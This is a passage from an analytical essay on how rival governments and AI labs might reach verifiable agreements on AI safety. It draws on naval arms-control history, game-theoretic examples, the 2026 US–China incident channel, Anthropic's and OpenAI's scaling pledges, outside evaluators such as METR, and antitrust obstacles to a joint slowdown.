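A more difficult objection remains open. If the United States learns how to make binding promises about its use of AI, other countries have more reason to threaten it until it makes them, and they might demand much more than respect for their sovereignty. At present, a rival gains little by extracting a promise about what the United States will do in ten years, because it could not rely on the promise. A counterparty that treats the outcome as zero-sum would have the most reason to make such threats, because it would welcome almost any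 limit on American power.

Patell and Guest suggest concentrating on methods that work for reasonable demands but for little else. By that standard, weapons that can fire only after an attack are safer than chips in a foreign country, because the chips could guarantee any promise, including an unreasonable one. The United States could also require any country that asks for such a guarantee to give the same one in return. A government that wanted only to survive would lose little by agreeing.

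## Terms that rivals can accept

Two governments may fail to sign an agreement even if they could verify compliance, because one thinks the terms help the other more. Different terms can sometimes meet that objection, even if both governments remain just as concerned about their rival's gains.

### Help that reaches both equally

If a party values a deal at its own gain minus *k* times its rival's gain, it will accept a deal that benefits both sides equally at any *k* below 1. A direct line for warnings can be such a deal.

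During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link the next year. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American aircraft were going to the ship's aid. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

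A hotline is useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined a call from the American defence secretary. Governments often show anger by refusing to talk, so a channel between leaders may fail when they need it most. A channel between technical staff might stay open longer.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted by VOA, says Washington and Beijing would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He expects the notification channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A rival that receives a report of a model breaking into a network also learns how capable the model is. A government could limit its warning to which systems were affected and how to contain the damage, though the other side might need to know how the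 model got in.

### Fixed ratios and the Washington Naval Conference

Suppose A has 10 battleships and B has 6, and each scraps half. B's fleet is still 60% of A's, so if both sides judge their position by the ratio, neither has lost ground and both save money. (A party that compares the savings themselves may still object. A saves the upkeep of five ships and B of three, so B refuses if its *k* is above 0.6.)

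After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships at great expense. On 12 November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they scrap 66 ships, built and unbuilt, and limit their fleets to a ratio of 10:10:6. He said the ratio reflected existing strength, including ships under construction. Japanese experts counted differently and wanted Japan's share to be 7 instead of 6.

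Japan's naval planners assumed that an attacking fleet needed about one and a half times the defender's strength. At a ratio of 10:7, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, and at 10:6, 1.67 times. The choice between these ratios therefore seemed to decide who would win a war near Japan, and the two countries had opposing interests in that outcome.

American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's cables. Their chief, Herbert Yardley, later published some of the cables in *The American Black Chamber* (1931). On 28 November Tokyo told its delegates to avoid a clash with the United States and to try for 6.5 if they could not get 7. If that failed too, they could accept 6 in return for a promise to leave Pacific defences as they were. Hughes held out for 6, and in December Japan accepted.

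In return, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to strengthen their bases across much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines and Guam. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted it to scrap. The United States and Britain got extra ships to preserve the ratio. The treaty of February 1922 set the limits at 525,000 tons for each of them and 315,000 for Japan.

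According to the cables, Japan would settle for a ratio of 6 if the bases stayed as they were, and perhaps not otherwise. Freezing the bases gave Japan much of the security it had hoped to get from a ratio of 7, because an American fleet would have no strong base near Japan. Hughes gave up little by agreeing to the freeze, since Congress was unlikely to pay for such bases anyway.

The codebreakers' value to Hughes is harder to judge. At a ratio of 10 to 6.5 instead of 10 to 6, Japan would have had 26,250 more tons, less than the largest battleship the treaty allowed. Hughes might have held firm without the decoded cables, since he had announced his figures in public. Japan was spending roughly a third of its national budget on the navy, and Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who led its delegation, thought the country could not afford a war with the United States.

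A party pushed to the worst deal it would accept has little to lose by leaving later. Many Japanese officers never accepted the ratio. Naval competition moved to cruisers, whose numbers the Washington treaty did not limit. The London treaty of 1930 limited cruisers too and caused an uproar in Japan. A year later, the Japanese public learned about the cables from Yardley's book. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired two years later. A ratio half a point higher might not have saved the treaty, because by then the Japanese navy wanted equality.

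Still, the treaty held back the battleship race for well over a decade, partly because battleships are hard to hide. A ratio of AI computing power would be harder to check. A country could also get around it by training models more efficiently, much as the treaty's signatories turned to building cruisers. And the country with the smaller number would have to formally accept second place.

### Small steps in turn

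In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side make a small concession before any deal. It should announce the step, carry it out on schedule, invite the other side to respond in whatever way it likes, and continue making concessions for a while even if the other side doesn't reciprocate. No step should be large enough to endanger the country if the rival ignores the step. Osgood called this "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT.

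Suppose the side that takes a step loses 1 and the other side gains 2. If A takes a step and B does not reciprocate, B avoids losing 1 and denies A a gain of 2. At *k* = 0.5, this is worth 2 to B in total, while each later exchange would have been worth 0.5, so B should reciprocate only if it expects more than four further exchanges. Dividing a large exchange into ten small ones therefore gives B a reason to reciprocate the first, because nine more would follow. But if both sides know which step is the last, B has no reason to reciprocate that one, and anticipating this can remove the reason to take each earlier step. Leaving the number of steps open works better. At *k* = 1, the exchanges are worth nothing to B, so it never reciprocates.

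The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought President Kennedy had tried something like this in 1963. On 10 June Kennedy said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, Khrushchev said he was halting production of strategic bombers, and each side dropped an objection to something the other wanted at the United Nations. The test ban followed that summer. But Khrushchev already had reasons to seek an agreement, so these steps may only partly explain the treaty.

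Mikhail Gorbachev had less success when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985. He extended the halt several times while the United States kept testing, then resumed testing in February 1987. Svenn Lindskold's 1978 review of laboratory research found support for many of Osgood's rules, though students playing for small stakes risk much less than governments do.

### Agreements that lapse

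A party may refuse a long agreement because it cannot tell who will gain more from it. Suppose a 12-month pause makes A and B each safer by 2 a month, but has an even chance of also shifting 3 a month from B to A. At *k* = 0.5, B values a month without the shift at 1 and a month with it at −3.5. B's expected value for the year is −15, so it refuses.

If the pause instead lapses after one month unless both sides renew it, B expects to lose 1.25 in that month. If the shift does not appear, B renews and gains 1 in each of the other 11 months, so the offer is worth −1.25 + 0.5 × 11 = 4.25 to B. B would accept a first term of up to three months.

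Automatic lapse also lets B end the agreement by doing nothing, so B doesn't have to accuse anyone of cheating. In May 2025 the United States and China suspended most of their new tariffs on each other for 90 days. They extended the truce for another 90 days in August and for a year in November. Neither had to commit in May to an 18-month truce.

Each time a short agreement comes up for renewal, a party can demand something new for staying, and a party that expects the agreement to end soon has less to lose by cheating. In a pause on AI, both sides would also have to prepare for a restart, which could look like preparation to break out. Short terms suit a pause best when the conditions for policing it are changing, as in Gan's model, where a growing stock of chips leaves less time to catch a cheat.

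### Payments and linked issues

If an agreement favours one side, that side can pay the other to make up the difference. The payment should help the recipient without making it more dangerous to the payer, which rules out advanced chips. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, diluted for use in power stations. Russia received about $17 billion over 20 years, and the United States got rid of material for thousands of weapons. The United States paid after each delivery, so it did not have to rely on Russia's promises.

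Payments can also reward a party for being dangerous. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two nuclear reactors in return for freezing its plutonium programme. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. A government that treats the outcome as zero-sum may find it humiliating to pay a rival.

Linkage uses a second issue in place of the payment. Suppose an AI agreement gives A 14 and B 6, while a trade agreement gives A 6 and B 14. At *k* = 0.5, each side subtracts half the other's gain from its own. B therefore values the AI agreement at 6 − 7 = −1 and rejects it, and A rejects the trade agreement for the same reason. Together, the two agreements give each side 20, which each values at 20 − 10 = 10, so both sign.

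The AI terms of September 2026 were part of such a package. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), Washington and Beijing also backed lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and kept working on American complaints about shortages of Chinese rare earths. Both governments can easily defend the equal sums at home, whatever the goods are worth to each side.

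Linked agreements can fail together. In 1974 Congress tied normal trade with the Soviet Union to freer emigration, mainly for Soviet Jews. Moscow called this interference and cancelled the trade agreement. Emigration, which had already begun to drop, fell further. Rivals might need trade concessions before they sign a pause on AI, but a warning line should not depend on those concessions, since a trade dispute could then shut it down.

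### Making failure cheaper

Rivals who cannot agree on terms may still agree on how to bargain over them. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed this idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In their paper, players hand a game to representatives without knowing how the representatives will play it, and can agree to give them a different game instead. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if every player is certain to do at least as well as in the original game, however the representatives play. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, applies the term more broadly to a change in how parties bargain that leaves them all better off regardless of their original strategies.

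*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé et al.) gives the example of two parties about to fight over a territory. They instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as it had of winning the war. Neither gives up any of its claim, and both avoid the losses of fighting. They don't need to agree on a fair split, but they do need to agree on how likely each was to win, which rivals often dispute.

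A ban on one kind of weapon needs less agreement. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas in war without settling anything the parties might fight about. Two governments could similarly agree not to use AI agents to attack each other's hospitals and power grids. If this spares each side the same losses, it should appeal to anyone with a *k* below 1.

An obvious objection to making failure less destructive is that people bargain harder when they have less to lose. Suppose again that two parties would split 100 evenly but can each try to commit to getting 60, as in Crawford's model. If a commitment holds 40% of the time and failure leaves both with nothing, each party tries half the time in equilibrium. If failure instead gives each party 30, each does better by trying, whatever the other does.

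| | Chance of failure | Each side's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Failure gives each nothing | 4% | 48 |
| Failure gives each 30, and both bargain as before | 4% | 49.2 |
| Failure gives each 30, and both always try for 60 | 16% | 46.8 |

With harder bargaining, both end up worse off than if they had left failure as costly as it was.

The reply is that a safe Pareto improvement includes a commitment to bargain as if failure were still just as bad, as in the table's middle row. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects parties to take part only if doing so does not encourage the other side to demand more. It has not settled how to define this condition. Under one version, a party's demands must not depend on whether the other side takes part, and under a stricter one, they must not depend on whether the party expects the other side to take part.

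DiGiovanni and others found conditions under which each party would choose such a scheme out of self-interest, as Macé and colleagues explain. If everyone uses it, no party ends up worse off than under the agreement it likes least. In a territorial dispute, for example, no party does worse than if it had handed over the whole territory. But the parties must commit at the same time, know each other's payoffs, and be able to verify each other's commitments.

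AI systems that could read each other's code might meet the last condition. Governments cannot inspect each other's bargaining plans this way. They could give a mediator their demands in sealed envelopes before discussing how to limit the damage from failure, but this would not help if they had expected that discussion and raised their demands beforehand.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

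*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that when Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, their governments were already discussing AI guardrails that Trump rejected in public. The two leaders agreed on the incident channel and a dialogue about risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and China's State Council called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". This let each government present the agreement in its own words, but they will need to agree on what "incident" means for the channel to work.

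Washington immediately set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in a speech that the US and China should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. He expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

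Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced their understanding on human involvement in major military operations, which he said had "nothing to do with competition". But VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. China's official news agency said Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's foreign ministry used similar words and did not mention limits on military systems. The Czech article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

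The same rule could also affect the two armed forces differently. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. If he is right, a strict requirement for human approval would reduce the advantage China hopes to gain, while a loose one would change little for either side.

Neither government has publicly accepted a slowdown, a limit on computing power, or inspections. Trump has said the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Bessent said American labs needed to keep their lead. He also said China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy under licence while it tried to develop its own. Both governments seem willing to lose some trade to avoid depending on or strengthening the other.

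On 20 November Trump also said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but he gave no details or dates, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Eight days later, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree on an AI safety pact in November 2027, but he would need both Washington and Beijing to approve it, enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* reports.

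### Safety work that rivals can share

Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods raises a problem that Bucknall and colleagues examined in 2025. They identified four dangers in joint safety research: it may make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other technology, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. They then checked four kinds of work for these dangers.

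Some researchers consider verification one of the safer areas for rivals to research together, because it mostly confirms claims that someone has already made. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used does not make the next model better. The main danger is that one side hides a way to fake compliance in the tools, so they suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. One precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

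Shared protocols also carry little risk if they only record what both sides already know. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a common definition of an AI incident, with rules on what to report and to whom. The US–China channel lacks both. Governments can try to write standards that favour their own companies, though the researchers think this has been the exception.

Shared infrastructure is riskier, because computers and software meant for safety research can also train more capable models. Joint evaluations are also riskier, especially those that test whether a model can help make biological or nuclear weapons, because they may reveal what a government knows about those weapons. The United States and China could more safely compare how they organize tests, such as how long evaluators get and who sees the results, and keep the most sensitive questions to themselves.

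## Agreements between rival labs

American labs can share safety work more easily than Washington and Beijing can, because the labs don't expect to fight a war with each other. But they compete for the same customers, and a lab that slows down to make its models safer may lose customers to one that doesn't.

Suppose two labs share a market worth 100, and each can either hold back its next model for extra safety work or race. If both make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one races, it takes 80 and the other keeps 20. Each lab that races also adds 20 to each lab's expected loss from accidents, since a disaster at one lab would probably damage the whole industry.

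| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 60 |
| **A races** | A 60, B 0 | A 10, B 10 |

The two labs do best together if both hold back, but A does worst if it holds back alone. Whatever B does, A gets 10 more by racing than by holding back, and B is in the same position. So both race, and each gets 10 instead of 50.

If A promises to hold back no matter what, B still does better by racing. The promise lowers A's payoff by 10 and raises B's by 50. A's investors will notice, and A's managers can recover the 10 at any time by breaking the promise.

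The result depends on how dangerous the labs think racing is. If each racing lab added more than 30 to everyone's expected loss, each would do better by holding back even if the other raced, and they would need no agreement. A lab that puts the figure at 5 would gain only 10 from a joint slowdown, but a further 25 by racing while the other waited. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint with a similar finding about a race between two players. The trailing player stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect.

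### Promises that bind only together

Now suppose A signs a promise to hold back only if B signs the same promise and keeps it. If B doesn't sign, A's promise never takes effect, and the labs race and get 10 each, as they would have without it. If B signs too, each gets 50. Signing therefore can't leave A worse off, as long as A can tell whether B is keeping its promise.

Both labs gain equally, so a conditional commitment like this can also appeal to a lab that cares about relative gains, as long as the weight *k* it puts on its rival's payoff is below 1.

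But B might sign and then race in secret. Suppose the race lasts 12 months, gains and risks build up evenly, and A starts racing again as soon as it detects the cheating. B then benefits from cheating only if A takes more than 9.6 months to notice. If B has *k* = 0.5, the threshold drops to about 4.4 months, because B also values the harm to A. In practice, an early lead may grow by itself, which would leave A less time to detect the cheating.

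The labs should therefore promise things that outsiders can check, such as when a large training run will start, or that an evaluator will finish testing a model before anyone uses it. A promise to "prioritize safety" is too vague to use as a condition.

The agreement also has to state clearly what starts and ends each lab's duties, and who decides. If one lab can judge for itself whether the other's safeguards are good enough, it can get out of the deal by finding fault with them. If suspicion alone ends the deal, a false alarm could restart the race, so an accused lab should have a few weeks to respond.

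Finally, the agreement has to include every rival close enough to matter. Suppose a third lab, C, enters and the market grows to 150. As before, a lab that holds back while another races keeps 20, and each racing lab adds 20 to everyone's expected loss.

| | A and B, each | C |
|---|---|---|
| All three hold back | 50 | 50 |
| Only C races | 0 | 90 |
| All three race | −10 | −10 |

If A and B hold back without C, C gains 40 by staying out. If they will hold back only if C joins, C gets 50 by signing and −10 by refusing, so it should sign. But C might not believe them, because once it has refused, A and B would still rather hold back together and get nothing than race and lose 10 each. Requiring everyone to join also lets any lab block the agreement, including one that gains nothing by signing because it sees no danger in racing.

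Labs can safely leave a rival out of an agreement to slow down only if it is far enough behind. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks that the leading American labs are usually only a few months apart, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. If he is right, American labs could slow down by six weeks without China, but they could not safely leave out a leading American rival for long. Repeated delays would eventually use up their lead over China.

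### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 committed the company to stricter safeguards once its models reached certain capability thresholds. The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer, if the models advance faster than the safeguards. Anthropic hoped other companies would copy the policy, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks.

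Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

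In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. More powerful models were available by the time longer laboratory studies ended. The federal government had shown little interest in safety rules, and no single company could provide some of the security that future models might need.

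Semafor reported that a board member defended the change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a more flexible approach than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The blogger thezvi replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would instead rely on arguments it found reasonable. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he expected to want to steer towards the Sirens later, and a lab facing commercial pressure has the same reason to bind itself.

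Anthropic's case for staying in the race is also incomplete. In the two-lab example, A's restraint alone still halves the expected accident loss, from 40 to 20. A lone pause makes the world less safe only if a careful lab at the front reduces the risk from its rivals by more than it adds itself. The spread of safety frameworks is some evidence that Anthropic influences its rivals. However, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that a company can set an example without being in the lead, though less powerfully, so Anthropic would lose only part of its influence by pausing. The difficulty of judging thresholds is a separate problem that would affect a joint promise just as much.

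Anthropic replaced the pledge with three commitments that depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
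| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The promise to match careful competitors is close to the conditional commitment in the example, but it applies only if "all competitors" are careful. If four rivals are careful and a fifth is not, Anthropic has no duty to delay. Anthropic itself also judges the evidence, and it admits that it will often lack the information to do so. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismissed another Anthropic pledge, to slow down if every rival did, as one "that never has to be kept".

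That description fits a conditional promise that nobody else joins. But if a rival published a matching promise and let outsiders check its safeguards, Anthropic would find it harder to explain why it wasn't slowing down.

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

In its charter, OpenAI has long promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a rival "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that OpenAI gives no measurable test of which projects would qualify.

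In April 2025 OpenAI added a rule to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. It also promised to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the rule.

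A threat to respond can deter a rival. In the two-lab example, B gains 50 by racing if A keeps holding back, but only keeps its original 10 if A races too. But OpenAI said only that it "may" respond, and a response that hardly increases the overall risk is unlikely to deter a rival. The clause is more useful to OpenAI as an exception to its own rules.

The promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far a lab can lower its safeguards. Two labs that both kept this promise could not drive each other's safeguards down, because neither could go below the other. A third lab that had not made the promise could still lead both to weaken their safeguards to just above its own level.

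The two companies' promises also have different defaults for when they don't know what their rivals are doing. OpenAI keeps its safeguards until it confirms that a rival has released a dangerous system without them. Anthropic can carry on without delaying for careful competitors until it has strong evidence about all of them.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In their July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", lab employees asked the US government for help with a slowdown. A government could bind all the American labs at once, which no single lab could do.

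Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on 12 September. He proposed that every frontier lab have outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that this commitment lets others check what the company does without slowing it down.

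Admitting evaluators is a sensible way to start. A lab gives up much less by doing this than by holding back alone, and it could give rivals the evidence they need for a joint slowdown. An evaluator who worked inside both labs could confirm that each was keeping its promise without telling either how the other trains its models.

Sam Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but a lab could still use the withheld model to build a more powerful one. Mark Zuckerberg refused to coordinate at all, which leaves Meta in the position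 of lab C.

Anthropic has carried out part of its promise on evaluators. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have less access, and some need permission to publish. The labs also choose their own evaluators, which gives evaluators a reason to avoid displeasing them.

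When Anthropic granted METR employee-level access, OpenAI had only promised to do the same, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. In December, thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* credited the labs with letting evaluators in but complained that they had not given the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

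An earlier project shows that such access can be useful even when a lab hides a great deal. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year before. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had redacted a lot and acknowledged that this made the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him explaining that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Rivals deciding whether to slow down could at least learn from the report that Anthropic had not done so yet.

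On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow more time to improve security and the model's behaviour. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Smaller in-house research continues, and the company is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and related work, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

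Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Its CEO, Amodei, wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, and recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models.

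In November, Anthropic did on its own some of what it had refused to promise in February. It chose a delay short enough that it would not lose the race, and it can decide for itself when to resume. Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date or would see the new one. However, Anthropic had already told investors in its share-listing prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, about a delay of more than a month. The company therefore probably did move the date, but the disclosure is not evidence that the delay made its models safer.

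Freedom Bunker reported that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases are weak evidence of how fast Google is training its next model, but they do not suggest a joint slowdown. By early December the labs had not announced a shared limit on the pace of development. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as arguing in September that regulation was the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

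### The antitrust obstacle

A joint slowdown may also be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide markets, without asking whether the companies had a good reason. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

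Labs that test each other's models can still compete on price and release dates, so a court would probably weigh the arrangement rather than condemn it outright. Agreeing to pause means agreeing to offer customers less, and Felstead warns that a court could see this as a restriction of output, one of the "paradigmatic examples" of what the Sherman Act was meant to prevent. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. Felstead suggests fear of antitrust scrutiny may explain the limit.

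A good safety reason might not make a pause legal, even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that competitive bidding among engineers would endanger the public. The Court would not accept the defence that competition itself was dangerous, and labs defending a slowdown would have to make a similar argument.

Conditional commitments increase the antitrust risk. The Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade applies to agreements, so Anthropic could unilaterally delay its own model without violating the ban. But if every lab publicly promises to slow down when the others do, to protect itself from its rivals, and they all then slow down, a court could infer an agreement from those promises.

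Customers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses, so if a joint delay cost them $2 billion, the labs could owe $6 billion. For joint research, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act makes courts use the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so it could cover shared testing but probably not a pause. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that labs would also have to consider trade secrets, state AI laws and their duties to shareholders.

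*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) calls for new laws and official guidance. Felstead's later article proposes amending the research act to allow limits on output that address a specific danger. The limits would have to be temporary, public and open to review. Congress could also exempt the sharing of AI safety information, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.

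Without waiting for Congress, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could update the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Labs could also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. Neither step would stop a customer from suing, so both would help shared testing more than a joint pause.

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver in his September essay, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations of his proposal within hours. OpenAI's Chris Lehane thinks the labs don't need a waiver, and they already cooperate a good deal. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have had an arrangement for sharing information since March 2025. Competitors can also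 legally lobby together for a law that slows them all down, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961. Antitrust risk is therefore a poor reason not to share test results, but it is a serious obstacle to a private agreement on the pace of development.

Some critics think this obstacle should stay. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Amodei is using a familiar business strategy of accepting a burden and then asking the state to impose it on competitors. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race.

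The suspicion is reasonable even if Amodei is sincere. Labs that slow down together can spend less on computing and face less pressure to cut prices, so they might profit from a pause that prevented no accidents. The threat of a lawsuit gives them a reason to keep any agreement narrow. Felstead doesn't want to remove that threat entirely, since a few companies already dominate parts of the industry.

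An antitrust exemption could let labs agree to wait for the result of a named safety test, provided the agreement has a fixed end date and published terms. Discussing prices or customers would remain illegal. The exemption would make a joint slowdown less risky for the labs that want one, but Meta could still refuse to join.

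## Bargaining with regulators

Meta can refuse to join an agreement between labs, but it can avoid a law only by leaving the market. If talks with a company fail, a regulator can write a rule anyway or bring an enforcement action.

A regulator's threat to impose a rule is only as strong as the chance that the rule will pass and survive in court. Suppose a state could impose a testing rule that would cost a lab $40 million. The lab knows where the rule wastes effort, and could help draft a version that protects the public equally well and costs it $25 million. Both sides would gain from agreeing on that version, since the lab would save $15 million and the state could ask for some extra safety in return. But if the lab thinks it has an even chance of killing the original rule through lobbying or a lawsuit, refusing would cost it only $20 million on average, so it will turn down the deal.

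A regulator doesn't compete for the lab's customers, so it has less reason than a rival to count the lab's gains as losses. Elected officials may still benefit from punishing an unpopular industry. In an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

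The two sides will also negotiate the next rule. Officials may stop believing a company that exaggerates its costs, and companies will share less with an agency that leaks their secrets.

### Approval at home

A state official and a company's lobbyist may agree on a text that neither has the power to adopt. The official may need a legislature's vote and a governor's signature, and the lobbyist may need a board's consent. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international talks as two simultaneous games, in which negotiators bargain with each other and with the people at home who must ratify the result. Putnam called the set of agreements those people would approve the negotiator's win-set.

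Suppose a regulator would accept any testing period of at least 4 weeks, a lab would accept up to 10, and they tend to settle in the middle, at 7. If the legislature will reject anything under 8 weeks, they can only agree on 8 to 10, and the likely settlement rises to 9. The regulator gets a longer test because it has less freedom to compromise. But if the legislature demands 11 weeks, there is no deal, even though the regulator and the lab would both have accepted 7.

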